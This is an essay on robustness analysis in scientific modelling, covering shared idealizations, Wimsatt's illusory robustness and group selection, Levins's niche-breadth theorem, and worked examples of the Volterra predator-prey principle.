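# Robustness analysis across models and the problem of shared idealizations

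## What it means for a result to hold across several models

Robustness analysis means varying a model's assumptions, or comparing several models, to see which results stay the same. Ecologists do it with equations for predators and prey, economists with models of where firms settle, and climate scientists with collections of simulations. Engineers do something similar when they run independently written programs side by side, or prove a system safe under more than one description of its surroundings. People who use these methods usually trust a result more if it appears in every model than if it appears in only one. Philosophers of science have argued for decades about whether they should, because the models are all false.

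A model is about some part of the world, its target system, and it nearly always describes that system wrongly somewhere. An idealization is an assumption that the modeller makes deliberately, knowing or believing it to be false of the target system. For example, a physicist may assume that a block slides without friction, and a biologist may treat the number of rabbits in a field as a quantity that can take any value, including 212.6. Some idealizations serve only to make the mathematics solvable, and philosophers call these tractability assumptions. Others leave out details that nobody has measured, or leave out every cause but one so that its effect is easier to see.

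False assumptions in a model make it hard to tell where a result comes from. The ecologist Richard Levins, whose 1966 essay on model building started the modern discussion, contrasted mathematical models with maps. Everyone knows that places next to each other on a map are next to each other on the ground, that the colours are arbitrary, and that a microscope would show only the fibres of the paper. With a mathematical model of a population, nobody can be sure in advance which features represent the population and which come from the way the model was built. Levins proposed treating the same problem with several models that simplify in different ways, and described truth as "the intersection of independent lies".

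### Core, auxiliaries and robust theorems

The economist Thomas Schelling's checkerboard model shows the parts of the method. To study how a town becomes segregated, Schelling placed households from two equally large groups at random on a checkerboard and gave each a mild preference about its neighbours. As Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen (2023) recount in *Robustness analysis*, the households end up in homogeneous clusters even when each wants only a third of its neighbours to come from its own group. A household with too few neighbours from its own group moves away, which leaves its former neighbours from that group with one fewer such neighbour. Some of them then fall below a third and move as well.

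The core of a set of models is the assumptions that all the models share and that are meant to produce the result. Here the core is that there are two groups and that a household moves when fewer than a third of its neighbours belong to its own group. Everything else used to derive the clusters is an auxiliary assumption: the square grid, the equal size of the groups, and the rule for choosing a new square.

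Real towns are not laid out as checkerboards, so the grid is an idealization. A modeller can test whether it matters by replacing it with an irregular map of plots and running the process again. If the clusters still form, the modeller has discharged the idealization by showing that the result follows without it. After enough such replacements, the modeller may state a robust theorem, a claim of the form "other things equal, if the core holds, the result follows". For the checkerboard, the theorem would be that, other things equal, if households move whenever their own group falls below a third of their neighbours, neighbourhoods become homogeneous.

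The claim that a result holds across several models can mean two things. Houkes and Vaesen, in *Robust!*, separate a mathematical theorem from a causal one. The mathematical theorem is that every model on a given list that has a certain structure entails a certain result. The causal theorem is that where real households behave as the modelled ones do, real neighbourhoods sort themselves. Running more models can establish the mathematical theorem, but establishing the causal one requires interpreting the structure as a cause in the world, which computation cannot do.

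In all the versions described so far, a household that wants to move can take any empty square. None of them includes rents, landlords who turn tenants away, or banks that refuse mortgages. Free movement is therefore a shared idealization, a false assumption present in every model compared. Even if a thousand versions produced clusters, on grids and irregular maps alike, their agreement would not show whether the same preferences would have the same effect in a town where moving is expensive or restricted.

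### Three ways to vary a model

Weisberg and Reisman (2008), in *The Robust Volterra Principle*, distinguished three types of robustness according to what the modeller changes.

Parameter robustness concerns numbers. The modeller keeps the model as it is and alters the size of the board, the number of households, or how many squares away a household can see. (Sensitivity analysis is a close relative, and in some fields another name for the same thing. Elsewhere it has a wider aim, which is to find out how the output responds to each input and which inputs matter most, whether or not anything stays constant.)

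To test structural robustness, the modeller changes the assumptions themselves by removing, adding or replacing one. For example, households might wait several rounds before acting on their discontent, or pay to move.

A result is representationally robust if it still holds when the system is described in a different kind of model. Schelling's board represents individual households, but a modeller could instead write equations for each group's share of the population in each district. If segregation appears there too, it is not an artefact of representing people as counters on squares.

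Changing the modelling framework looks like the most severe test of a result, and Houkes and colleagues agree that models built with different techniques have a stronger intuitive claim to be independent. They add that results that survive such a change are hard to find, and that failures may be more useful. One of their examples concerns simulations of how scientific communities choose between rival theories. Several simulations built in different frameworks gave the same result about how the pattern of communication among scientists affects the outcome. A later group of modellers represented scientists as exchanging arguments and could not reproduce the finding. By identifying what their model contained and the earlier ones lacked, they could specify the learning conditions under which the earlier result holds.

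None of the three types varies everything. A modeller who changes the parameters holds the structure fixed, and one who changes a tractability assumption normally holds the assumptions about causes fixed. Even two different frameworks must both represent the core, or they would not be models of the same thing. So the models always share something that could be responsible for their agreement.

### Wimsatt's case for agreement, and his warning

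The philosopher William Wimsatt gave the general argument for trusting robust results in a 1981 paper, reprinted in Soler, Trizio and colleagues' *Characterizing the Robustness of Science* (2012). He observed that scientists take several derivations, measurements or means of detection that are at least partly independent, look for what stays the same across them, work out how far this agreement extends and what it depends on, and try to explain where it fails. Ordinary perception works in much the same way. We believe a table is there because we see and feel its edges in roughly the same places, and few illusions could fool both senses at once.

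Part of his argument is arithmetic from reliability engineering. Suppose each step of an argument has probability *p* of being wrong, independently of the others. An argument that needs all *m* of its steps succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)^*m*, which falls as steps are added. With *p* at 0.1 and ten steps, it is about 0.35. Suppose instead that *m* independent arguments lead to the same conclusion, each with probability *p* of failing. The probability that they all fail is *p*^*m*, which falls as arguments are added. For three arguments with *p* at 0.1, it is one in a thousand.

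For models, *p* has to be the chance that a false assumption produces the result, since an idealized model certainly contains one. The multiplication is legitimate only if the derivations fail independently. Suppose that half of the 10 percent risk in each of three derivations comes from a single assumption that all three use. The chance that all three go wrong together is then about 5 percent, fifty times the earlier figure, and a hundred further derivations with the same assumption would not bring it below 5 percent.

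Wimsatt called this danger illusory robustness, in which investigators wrongly presume, on weak evidence, that their routes to a result are independent. His main example was group selection, the idea that natural selection can act on whole groups of organisms as well as on individuals, so that a trait may spread because groups that have it do better. By the 1970s biologists had built a number of mathematical models of group selection. Nearly all of them implied that it was possible in principle but would matter only at extreme parameter values, which would rarely occur in nature.

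The biologist Michael Wade then tested group selection in laboratory populations of flour beetles. It was strong, and over a wide range of conditions it could overwhelm opposing individual selection. A laboratory result cannot show that group selection is common in the wild, but this one appeared to contradict the models, so Wade examined twelve of them. Most of their simplifications differed, as they should in a good robustness analysis, but five assumptions kept recurring. All five were biologically unrealistic, and each by itself made group selection look weaker. One was that a single gene locus controls the trait. Another was, in effect, that groups differ in how long they last but not in how fast they reproduce, which leaves out the stronger of the two sources of selection.

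Each of the twelve models made at least three of the five false assumptions, and five models made all of them, so any two models shared at least one. The case shows that overlapping false assumptions can bias the results of a whole set of models even if no single assumption appears in all of them, as long as they all push the answer in the same direction. The modellers included both supporters and critics of group selection, so partisanship does not explain the errors. Wimsatt blamed the habit of seeing a group as a mere collection of individuals, which made the assumptions look too natural to notice.

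### Models and measurements

Wimsatt treated perception, experiment and mathematical derivation as members of one family. The philosopher of science James Woodward objected to treating them too much alike. His *Some varieties of robustness* (2006) distinguishes several meanings of the word. A conclusion may hold when a statistician analyses the same data under different specifications (inferential robustness). A result may follow from several sets of model assumptions (derivational robustness). Several instruments or experiments may give the same value (measurement robustness). And a relationship may continue to hold as circumstances change, which is a mark of causation rather than mere correlation. Woodward warned that the reasons for valuing one kind of robustness do not automatically support another.

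Suppose a mercury thermometer, an electronic sensor and an infrared camera all show that a room is at 21 degrees. Each instrument responds to the room and could err in its own way, so it would be a strange coincidence if all three were wrong and still agreed. Three versions of Schelling's segregation model don't respond to any actual town, so their agreement shows what follows from their assumptions.

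In *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*, Lehtinen defends the value of agreement among models but accepts that deriving a result a second time adds no observation, whereas a result shared by several experiments is itself empirical evidence. Lehtinen also accepts that derivational robustness can give a claim about the world empirical support only indirectly, through assumptions for which there is already evidence.

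### Two senses of support

How much agreement among models supports a result depends on what "support" means. Philosophers call it confirmation and use the word in two senses. Evidence confirms a claim incrementally if it raises the claim's probability. It confirms a claim absolutely if it makes the claim probable, which by the usual convention means above one half, though a person about to act on the claim may want a much higher probability. A finding that raises a hypothesis's probability from 2 percent to 10 percent gives it strong incremental confirmation but leaves it very likely false. Lehtinen claims only incremental confirmation for robustness and thinks many of the criticisms would be apt if anyone claimed more.

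It also matters which claim the models support. A robust theorem is conditional, so a person can be nearly certain of it and still doubt the result, because the core may not hold. Suppose a modeller gives the result a probability of 0.9 if the core holds, and gives the core itself a probability of 0.3. The chance that the core holds and the result follows is then 0.27. Further models that raised the 0.9 to 0.99 would lift this to about 0.30, while field evidence that raised the core from 0.3 to 0.9 would lift it to 0.81. Philosophers still dispute whether the extra models count as confirmation at all, but judging by this example, testing the core is likely to help more than adding models.

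When several models agree, we need to find out what the modellers varied, what all the models share, and what evidence ties the models to the target system. The evidence is the easiest to forget, because a large, careful robustness analysis can be completed without it. Houkes and Vaesen imagine a study of weights joined by springs on a frictionless plane, in which every model, whatever the stiffness of its springs, shows some behaviour that people also observe in reality. They argue that even this study gives no new reason to believe in frictionless planes, since "robustness analysis cannot confirm its own constraints". Similarly, clusters may appear on the checkerboard however far the households can see, but we can learn about a particular city from this only if we have reason to think that some model in the set describes that city well enough. That reason would have to come from records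 of who moved, where they went and why.

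## Levins's niche-breadth theorem and the strategy of several models

In the 1960s, population geneticists and population ecologists used different mathematics to describe populations. Population geneticists tracked how common each gene was but usually assumed a constant environment. Population ecologists let the environment vary and included several species, but they treated all members of a species as genetically identical, so nothing could evolve. Levins (1966) argued in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* that biologists had to combine the two approaches, because evidence was growing that evolution can happen about as fast as populations rise and fall. His later examples, collected by Odenbaugh (2006) in *The strategy of "The strategy of model building in population biology"*, include insects that became resistant to DDT and plants that came to tolerate heavy metals.

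Levins thought that a model that tried to include everything would be useless. He estimated that it would need perhaps 100 simultaneous partial differential equations, with time lags, and hundreds of measured parameters. Many of the parameters would each take a lifetime to measure, and biologists had only vague definitions of some others. The equations had no exact solution and were too much for the computers of the day. Even if somebody solved them, the answer would consist of quotients of sums of products of parameters, which would have "no meaning for us". Computers have since removed much of the difficulty of solving the equations, but the parameters still have to be measured, and a biologist who cannot explain why a simulated population crashed has not learned much from the simulation.

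So the modeller has to simplify, and which simplifications are legitimate depends on the question. The founders of population genetics, Haldane, Fisher and Wright, all assumed a constant environment, though they knew this was false. They were asking whether weak natural selection could account for evolutionary change. If the strength of selection varies between 0.001 and 0.01, its effect falls between the effects of those two constant values, so including the variation would only have complicated their answer. The same assumption is no use for studying how species adapt to variable environments, because it leaves out the variation.

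### Generality, realism and precision

Levins wanted models that apply to many species, include the causes that really operate, and give exact numbers. He held that nobody can have all three at once, and described three strategies, each of which gives up one.

Fishery biologists gave up generality. They kept only the parameters that matter for one organism over a short period, measured those well, solved the equations numerically and obtained predictions they could test in that fishery. Physicists who moved into biology tended to give up realism. They wrote general equations for predators and prey that ignored time lags and the effect of crowding within a species, and hoped that the errors would cancel or at least show where to add detail. Levins and his collaborator Robert MacArthur gave up precision. Their models, often just graphs, specified whether a curve rises or falls, or which way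 it bends, but not its equation. Their predictions were therefore comparisons, for example between tropical and temperate species.

The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist Steven Orzack later objected that in some cases nobody can vary the three properties independently, so there is no necessary trade-off among them. Odenbaugh (2003) replied in *Complex Systems, Trade-Offs, and Theoretical Population Biology* that Levins's claim is about the practice of building models as well as their formal properties. On this reading, equations are insoluble or meaningless only for people with certain tools and limited time. This seems the better reading of the 1966 text, where every complaint about the complete model concerns what a person could measure, solve or understand. It also implies that the trade-off can ease as the tools improve.

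Levins wanted several models of each problem, built around "a common biological assumption", because giving up precision does not remove false assumptions. *Socio-ecological webs and sites of sociality* (Taylor 2000) traces his phrase about independent lies to old advice that left-wing readers of mainstream newspapers should look for the truth in the points on which the papers agreed. The advice fails if all the papers print the same false story from the same news agency.

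### Specialists, generalists and mixtures

Levins's example of a robust theorem is that in an uncertain environment species evolve broad niches and tend toward polymorphism. A niche is the range of conditions a species can live in and resources it can use, and a polymorphic population contains two or more distinct types.

His first model uses what he called fitness sets. Each type of organism has one environment that suits it best, and its fitness, roughly the number of offspring it leaves, falls as conditions depart from that. Levins assumed that the types' fitness curves differ only in where they peak, although he knew that real curves also differ in height and width. With two habitats, each type is a point on a graph whose axes are its fitness in each habitat. The points for all available types make up the fitness set.

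In a simple example, an insect with one generation a year lives on wet and dry ground and meets wet conditions 60 percent of the time. A wet specialist has fitness 1 in wet conditions and 0.1 in dry, a dry specialist has the reverse, and a generalist has 0.4 in both. With these values every population shrinks, but tripling them all would not change the comparisons. If fitness in wet conditions is plotted against fitness in dry, the average for a mixed population lies on the straight line between the points for its members. An equal mix of the two specialists averages 0.55 in each habitat, compared with the generalist's 0.4. Levins called a fitness set concave when, as here, the generalist's point falls below that line. This happens when the habitats differ by more than one individual can tolerate.

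The best population depends on how the insects experience the variation. Suppose each insect moves among many small patches during its life, 60 percent of them wet. Its fitness is then the ordinary average, 0.6*w* + 0.4*d*, where *w* and *d* are its fitnesses on wet and dry ground. Suppose instead that whole years are wet or dry, with 60 percent of them wet. Population size is multiplied by *w* in each wet year and by *d* in each dry one, so the long-run growth rate per generation is the geometric mean, *w*^0.6 × *d*^0.4.

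| Population | Fitness, wet | Fitness, dry | Average over patches | Growth over years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet specialists | 1 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Dry specialists | 0.1 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| Generalists | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 62% wet, 38% dry specialists | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.56 |

A population of wet specialists does best when conditions vary over patches, but a mixture of wet and dry specialists does best when they vary over years. In a decade of six wet years and four dry ones, the wet specialists shrink to 0.0001 of their original number, because each dry year leaves a tenth of them. The mixture shrinks to 0.0031, about thirty times as many. Levins's result for a concave fitness set is that diverse patches lead to specialization on the more common habitat and diverse years lead to polymorphism. If the habitats were more alike, so that the generalist had fitness 0.7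 in both, the generalist would do best in either case.

In *Phenotypic diversity as an adaptation to environmental uncertainty*, Donaldson-Matasci, Lachmann and Bergstrom (2008) treat each type as dividing its reproductive effort between the environments. They show that the best mixture puts effort into each environment in proportion to how often that environment occurs. The wet specialist in the example puts about 9 percent of its effort into dry conditions, so the population needs slightly more than 60 percent wet specialists to put 60 percent of its effort into wet conditions. A mixture is best only over a limited range of environmental frequencies, and if more than about 91 percent of years were wet, a population of wet specialists alone would grow fastest.

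### A fixed amount of fitness to distribute

Levins's second model drops the assumption about the shape of the fitness curve. The environment, *s*, can now take any value along a continuous range, and *P*(*s*) is how often each value occurs. The population has a fixed total fitness, *C*, to distribute over the range, so raising fitness in one environment lowers it elsewhere. The calculus of variations, a method for finding the best curve, then gives the optimal *W*(*s*), the fitness in each environment.

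If the environment varies over small patches, the population should put all its fitness into the most common environment. If it varies over time, the population should maximize the average logarithm of fitness, which is the logarithm of the geometric mean, and the best curve is *W*(*s*) = *C* × *P*(*s*). A more variable environment has a flatter, wider *P*(*s*), so the best niche is wider too. The logarithm of growth at this optimum is log *C* minus the uncertainty of the environment, measured as the average of −log *P*(*s*).

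Levins counted the agreement between these two models as adding to the robustness of the theorem, because one has a few separate habitats and the other a continuum, and because they do not represent the difference between environments in the same way. But if we reduce the continuum to wet and dry years again and give the population a total fitness of 1.1 to distribute, the formula gives it 0.66 in wet years and 0.44 in dry, with growth of 0.56. These are the mixture's figures in the table, because the wet and dry fitnesses of any mixture of the two specialists also add up to 1.1. In this case the two models are the same calculation, so their agreement does not make the theorem more robust.

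The second model does not include polymorphism directly either, because it deals with the fitness of the whole population. Levins added that if the environment varies more widely than any one individual can cope with, a mixture of types will be the optimum.

### One locus with two alleles

Levins himself pointed out that both models "use optimization arguments and ignore the genetic system". They identify the best population without showing that evolution would produce it. He claimed only that populations would differ in the direction of their optima, and admitted that even this was not obvious. His third model therefore includes some genetics, with one locus (a position in the genome) and two alleles (alternative versions of the gene).

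In this model, the insect's wet specialists would carry two copies of a "wet" allele, its dry specialists two copies of a "dry" allele, and its generalists one of each. With random mating, a population can no longer consist of 62 percent of one specialist and 38 percent of the other, because their matings produce generalists. Levins used Fisher's result that, under fairly general conditions, selection moves gene frequencies toward the values that maximize the average logarithm of individual fitness.

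When each insect visits many patches, this amounts to maximizing the ordinary average. The three genotypes then score 0.64, 0.46 and 0.40, with the generalist lowest, so selection removes one allele or the other, depending on their starting frequencies. If the wet allele starts below 20 percent, the population ends up as dry specialists, with an average of 0.46 when it could have had 0.64. The two optimization models would not show that the population can end up with the lower average.

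Levins called an environment coarse-grained if each insect spends the important part of its life on either wet or dry ground. In such an environment, selection maximizes the geometric mean, and the best frequency for the wet allele is about 0.66. The population then contains 44 percent wet specialists and 45 percent generalists, and the rest are dry specialists. Its growth is 0.49, which is less than the 0.56 of the ideal mixture but more than the 0.40 of any single genotype. The niche is still broad and the population still polymorphic, so Levins concluded that the theorem held with genetics added.

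### What the three models have in common

All three models share the core assumption that no type does best everywhere. They also all derive broad niches by maximizing the average logarithm of fitness, an average that a very bad outcome lowers more than a very good one raises. Even the genetic model reintroduces this maximization, through Fisher's result. The theorem therefore depends on the claim that natural selection maximizes this quantity.

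Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues note that when the types in a mixture differ genetically, selection within the population generally changes their proportions. In the insect example, if both specialists breed true, a 62:38 mixture consists of 94 percent wet specialists after a single wet year. After six wet years and four dry ones, the population has shrunk to about 0.00006 of its original size, which is smaller than if it had contained only wet specialists. The thirtyfold advantage existed only because the calculation reset the mixture to its original proportions every year.

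A single genotype can produce several kinds of offspring at random, a strategy called bet-hedging. Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues model frogs that breed in temporary ponds, where tadpoles that develop slowly become larger frogs but may die if the pond dries first. When the mix of wet and dry years makes a single timetable inefficient, the best genotype produces some tadpoles that become frogs at 34 days and others at 48. Levins's diagrams work well for this case, and he discussed such random development himself in 1968. His claim about broad niches is therefore better supported than his claim about polymorphism, at least if polymorphism means genetic differences.

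All three models also omit crowding, with no limit on how many insects each habitat can support. Maynard Smith and Hoekstra (1980) added such a limit in *Polymorphism in a varied environment*. They wrote one equation for how many adults emerge from a habitat given the number of eggs laid there, and showed that two well-known models of coarse-grained environments are special cases of it. Two genetic types can coexist if the habitats are full and each produces a fixed number of adults, but not if the habitats are far from full.

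Even in full habitats, the conditions can be very narrow. When each type has a 10 percent advantage in its own habitat, and an insect with one copy of each allele has intermediate fitness, both alleles persist only if each of the two habitats supplies between 47.4 and 52.6 percent of the adults. With a 1 percent advantage, the range shrinks to between 49.75 and 50.25 percent. Letting the relative sizes of the habitats fluctuate between generations did not widen it. This difficulty does not show up in the invented insect because its specialists are ten times fitter in their own habitat than in the other. By the same conditions, both its alleles would persist for any wet share from about 17 to 83 percent.

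Maynard Smith and Hoekstra did find a model, by the geneticist John Gillespie, that tolerates much more variation. An individual with both alleles in this model always has a fitness closer to that of the better type. They also left out habitat choice, which makes polymorphism easier to maintain. So their paper does not refute Levins, but it shows that a factor absent from all his models can decide whether the polymorphism exists.

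### A theorem that one extra term reverses

Levins set a fragile theorem beside the robust one. The claim is that species with a high intrinsic rate of increase, *r*, have smaller populations on average. He reported that it follows from the logistic equation, the standard model of a population that grows until it fills its environment:

d*x*/d*t* = *rx*(*K* − *x*)/*K*

Here *x* is the population size and *K* is the carrying capacity, the number the environment can sustain. If *K* stays constant, the population settles at *K* whatever *r* is, so the claim must concern populations repeatedly pushed away from *K*.

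Another biologist, Egbert Leigh, had derived the same result from a different model, with many predator and prey species and no carrying capacity. Levins looked for the reason the two models agreed and found that they shared an accidental feature, so their agreement was not good evidence that the result was robust. In the logistic equation, a high *r* makes a small population grow faster toward *K*, as it should, but it also makes an overcrowded population shrink faster. With *K* at 1,000 and 1,500 animals present, the population falls at a rate of 75 a year if *r* is 0.1 and 375 a year if *r* is 0.5. The definition of *r* as a capacity for growth was not meant to include a capacity for dying off, and whether real species behave like this depends on how they use their resources.

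He then added a term, −*px*, for predators that remove a fixed proportion *p* of the population per unit of time. At equilibrium, growth balances predation:

*r*(1 − *x*/*K*) = *p*, so *x* = *K*(1 − *p*/*r*)

The equilibrium population rises with *r*. With *K* at 1,000 and *p* at 0.1, a species with *r* = 0.2 settles at 500 animals, one with *r* = 0.5 at 800, and one with *r* = 1 at 900. This reverses the original claim, and Levins concluded that nobody could assert the claim as a biological fact. According to Taylor, Levins habitually did this. He enjoyed setting up a model, such as one of a parasite and its host, and then upsetting it by adding a predator.

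Levins tested the niche theorem less severely than the fragile theorem, which failed when he added a cause that operates in nature. For the niche theorem, he changed how the three models represented fitness and inheritance, but he did not add a predator, a competitor or a limit on population size to any of them. Maynard Smith and Hoekstra cast doubt on the polymorphism by adding a cause that operates in nature.

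### What Levins was trying to do

Odenbaugh reads the essay as a manifesto for a group who called themselves simple theorists, among them Levins, MacArthur, Richard Lewontin and E. O. Wilson. Their rivals were systems ecologists such as Kenneth Watt, who thought computers had made simple models obsolete. Reviewing a book by Watt in 1968, Levins warned against identifying the modern study of ecosystems with "Fortran ecology", after the programming language. Between 1970 and 1974, Congress gave 40 million dollars to the American part of the International Biological Program, which included large computer models of ecosystems. Odenbaugh thinks Levins's real target in 1966 was the belief that there is one correct type of model. Michael Weisberg similarly reads the essay as essentially a justification for using several idealized models.

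Neither reading makes agreement among models a substitute for observation. Orzack and Sober objected in 1993 that Levins was offering a non-empirical form of confirmation, but Taylor, citing Levins's reply of the same year, denies that Levins was proposing a method to guarantee truth. Levins wrote in his 1966 essay that a good model "generates good testable hypotheses relevant to important problems".

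The essay does not report a test of the niche theorem. Its field data are measurements of niche breadth for ten kinds of Puerto Rican fruit fly, based on 21 collections made in 1962. Levins calculated the breadth by two formulas and called neither the true one. The formulas can rank flies differently. For example, *Drosophila melanogaster* has a broader niche than a fly labelled X6 by one formula (14.4 against 13.9) and a narrower one by the other (10.5 against 12.0). To test the theorem, Levins would also have had to measure how uncertain each fly's environment was.

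## The Volterra principle: what a pesticide does to predators and prey in different models

Levins had no field test to report for his niche theorem, but the Volterra principle, now the standard example of a robust theorem, began with field data. It states that if something keeps killing a predator and its prey at a steady rate, the prey become more numerous on average and the predators less numerous. A farmer who keeps spraying an insecticide that kills both a pest and the insects that eat it may therefore end up with more pests.

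The marine biologist Umberto D'Ancona compiled statistics of Adriatic fish catches from 1905 to 1923. Toward the end of the First World War, when fighting kept boats in port, predatory fish made up an unusually large share of the catch, and the share fell again when fishing recovered. D'Ancona thought that the pause in fishing had favoured the predators. In 1925 he took the problem to his father-in-law, the mathematical physicist Vito Volterra, hoping for mathematical support. Knuuttila and Loettgers (2016) point out in *Modelling as Indirect Representation?* that the idea was older. In 1884 E. Ray Lankester had proposed protecting edible fish by destroying their enemies in the same proportion as people removed the adult fish, and Volterra found the principle in Darwin.

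### Fish as colliding particles

Volterra began with each species alone. Prey without predators multiply, and predators without prey die out. To connect the two, as Knuuttila and Loettgers recount, he borrowed the "method of encounters" from mechanics. When two gases mix, doubling the density of either one doubles how often their particles collide. Volterra assumed that predators meet prey in the same way, so that twice as many of either species means twice as many kills. With *x* prey and *y* predators, this gives the Lotka-Volterra equations:

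d*x*/d*t* = *ax* − *bxy*

d*y*/d*t* = *dxy* − *cy*

Here *a* is the prey's growth rate without predators, *b* is the rate at which each predator removes prey, *c* is the predators' death rate, and *d* measures how much the predator population grows for each encounter with prey.

The equations contain many idealizations. Population sizes change smoothly, all members of a species are alike, and prey can multiply without limit and never hide. Predators never get full and affect one another only by eating the same prey.

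Knuuttila and Loettgers argue that Volterra made some of these assumptions to suit the available mathematics. For example, he treated population sizes as continuous because differential calculus requires it. Weisberg had used Volterra as an example of a theorist who invents a simple imaginary population and only later compares it with the world. They think this description fits only partly, because Volterra set out to isolate the causes at work in real fisheries and settled for a hypothetical system when the sea proved too complex for the methods of mechanics. They describe this kind of modelling as driven by its methods and oriented toward an outcome, in this case the change in D'Ancona's figures.

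Alfred Lotka, who had trained in physics and chemistry, had published equations of the same form in 1920. He began with a general scheme for systems whose parts exchange matter, inspired by the law of mass action, which relates the speed of a chemical reaction to the amounts of the reacting substances. Lotka and Volterra reached the same equations separately, but both took the product *xy* from theories of particles that meet at random. Their agreement is therefore no evidence that predators find their prey at random.

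### From 25 prey to 35

In this model the two populations rise and fall in a cycle that repeats forever. The prey's growth rate per head is *a* − *by*. Since the prey return to their starting number after each cycle, this rate must average zero over the cycle, so the average number of predators is *a*/*b*. The predators' growth rate per head is *dx* − *c*, so by the same reasoning the average number of prey is *c*/*d*.

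Now suppose that a biocide, a poison that harms both species, kills a proportion *k* of each per month. The growth rate of the prey drops from *a* to *a* − *k*, and the death rate of the predators rises from *c* to *c* + *k*. The averages become:

prey = (*c* + *k*)/*d*, predators = (*a* − *k*)/*b*

With *a* = 1, *b* = 0.1, *c* = 0.5, *d* = 0.02 and *k* = 0.2, the poison raises the average number of prey from 25 to 35 and lowers the average number of predators from 10 to 8. The average number of prey is the number the predators need to replace themselves, which is 25 without the poison and 35 when the poison is killing them as well.

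Fishing has the same effect as the poison, so a war that stops fishing reverses the change. In this example, predators rise from 8 of 43 animals (19 percent) to 10 of 35 (29 percent).

The result concerns long-run averages under continuous killing. A single spraying only moves the populations onto a different cycle with the same averages. A short trial of continuous spraying would not reveal the effect either. If the populations start at 25 and 10, where births and deaths balance, both begin to fall at 20 percent a month, and the prey increase only after the predators have become scarcer. If the dose is high enough that *k* exceeds *a*, the prey die out and the predators starve.

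### Limits, hiding places and full stomachs

No field can feed unlimited prey, so the first idealization to discharge is unlimited growth. Let the prey grow by the logistic equation instead, with a carrying capacity of *K* = 100, so that their growth term becomes *ax*(1 − *x*/*K*). The predators' equation has not changed, and they still need 25 prey before the spraying and 35 during it. Setting the growth of the prey to zero gives the number of predators:

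*y* = [*a*(1 − *x*/*K*) − *k*]/*b*

This is 7.5 before spraying and 4.5 during it. The populations in this model settle at these values instead of cycling. The principle has a limit here too, because at *k* = 0.5 the predators disappear, leaving 50 prey, and stronger poison then only reduces the prey.

Modellers have also given the prey places to hide, which Lehtinen uses as an example of changing an assumption without losing the result. Suppose that in the original model, with unlimited growth, ten of the prey are always out of reach, for instance in burrows. Predators then need 25 exposed prey without the poison and 35 with it. The poison therefore raises the total number of prey from 35 to 45 and lowers the number of predators from 14 to about 10.3.

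The Volterra principle is harder to establish for predators that get full. Weisberg had included them in an earlier paper, using a model in which the amount a predator eats levels off as prey become plentiful. Räz (2017), in *The Volterra Principle Generalized*, points out that the populations in this model can keep cycling around the equilibrium, the point at which births and deaths balance. The principle describes how the equilibrium moves, but nobody had shown that the equilibrium is also the populations' average size over time.

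Volterra's averaging argument does not close this gap. Over a full cycle, the predators' growth still averages zero, so the average amount that each one eats must match its death rate. In the original model, a predator that meets twice as many prey eats twice as many, so this average intake determines the average number of prey. But a predator that is nearly full eats almost the same amount whether there are 100 prey or 200, so many different average numbers of prey are compatible with the same intake.

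### Counting wolves and sheep one at a time

In all of these equations, a prey population that has fallen to a thousandth of an animal can still recover. Weisberg and Reisman therefore added two individual-based models, programs that track each animal separately. The programs use discrete steps of space and time and include chance in their rules, so the modeller has to run them and count the animals.

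One of the two programs they released adds a biocide to a model of wolves and sheep written for NetLogo, a programming environment for simulations of this type. According to NetLogo, the sheep in the simplest version of the model do not need to find food. In a fuller version, which is generally stable, the sheep must eat grass to keep up their energy and die when their energy runs out, and eaten grass takes a fixed time to regrow. Small populations in these programs can die out by chance, and the equations underestimate this risk.

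Weisberg and Reisman reported that the principle also held in the individual-based models, and they counted it as representationally robust. The result therefore does not seem to depend on treating animals as a continuous quantity. However, simulations show only what happens at the settings tried, which is weaker than a proof. Modelling animals individually also doesn't test the effect of interactions between predators unless the programmer includes them.

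Weisberg and Reisman extracted a core from their models, which they called negative coupling. A system is negatively coupled if more predators mean fewer prey, and more prey mean more predators. Their robust theorem is that, other things equal, a biocide that harms both species in such a system increases the prey and decreases the predators.

### Räz's general model

Räz replaced the list of equations with a single pair that contains two unspecified functions:

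d*x*/d*t* = *rx f*(*x*) − *p*(*x*)*y*

d*y*/d*t* = *p*(*x*)*y* − *my*

The function *f* describes how the growth rate of the prey depends on their number, and *p* is the amount that one predator eats when there are *x* prey. The predators die at rate *m*. The biocide lowers *r* by an amount ε and raises *m* by an amount δ. Räz proved that the ratio of predators to prey at equilibrium falls under these conditions:

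- *f* is positive when there are no prey and never increases as their number grows.
- *p* is zero when there are no prey and always increases with their number. Both functions are smooth enough to have a slope everywhere.
- ε is smaller than *r*, so that the prey can still grow.
- There is a number of prey at which *p* equals *m* and another at which it equals *m* + δ. If the environment has a capacity, both numbers are below it.

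The predator population is steady when *p*(*x*) equals the predators' death rate, and since *p* is increasing, a higher death rate requires more prey. The prey population is steady when its growth equals what the predators eat, so there are *r f*(*x*)/*p*(*x*) predators per prey animal. Poisoning lowers *r*, raises *p* and does not raise *f*, so this ratio must fall.

The original model is the case in which *f* is constant and *p* is proportional to *x*. Weisberg's versions with limited prey growth and predators that get full are also special cases, so Räz concluded that these models were never really independent and agreed because they were all of one type. His theorem also covers combinations that nobody had checked. A result may hold when a modeller replaces either of two idealizations alone but fail when the modeller replaces both, and Räz's proof rules this out for everything that *f*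 and *p* can represent. The proof does not extend to the individual-based models, which are not written as differential equations.

The theorem concerns the ratio, and the principle as Weisberg and Reisman stated it claims separately that the number of prey increases and the number of predators decreases. The proof also shows that the prey increase, but the predators need not decrease. If they are nearly full, extra prey hardly change what each one eats, and a poison that barely affects the prey can raise the equilibrium number of predators. For small doses, this happens only where the equilibrium is unstable, meaning that populations near it move away. This is because the equilibrium number of predators is *r* times *x f*(*x*)/*p*(*x*), and Räz's condition for a stable equilibrium is equivalent to this quantity falling as *x* rises.

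Räz describes two ways in which the ratio can rise instead. In the first, the growth rate of the prey increases with their number, which is plausible when there are few of them. In the second, each predator eats less when prey are plentiful, because the prey interfere with the hunting or are toxic. He calls his assumptions minimal, but that is slightly too strong, because the ratio still falls if *f* rises by a smaller proportion than *p* does.

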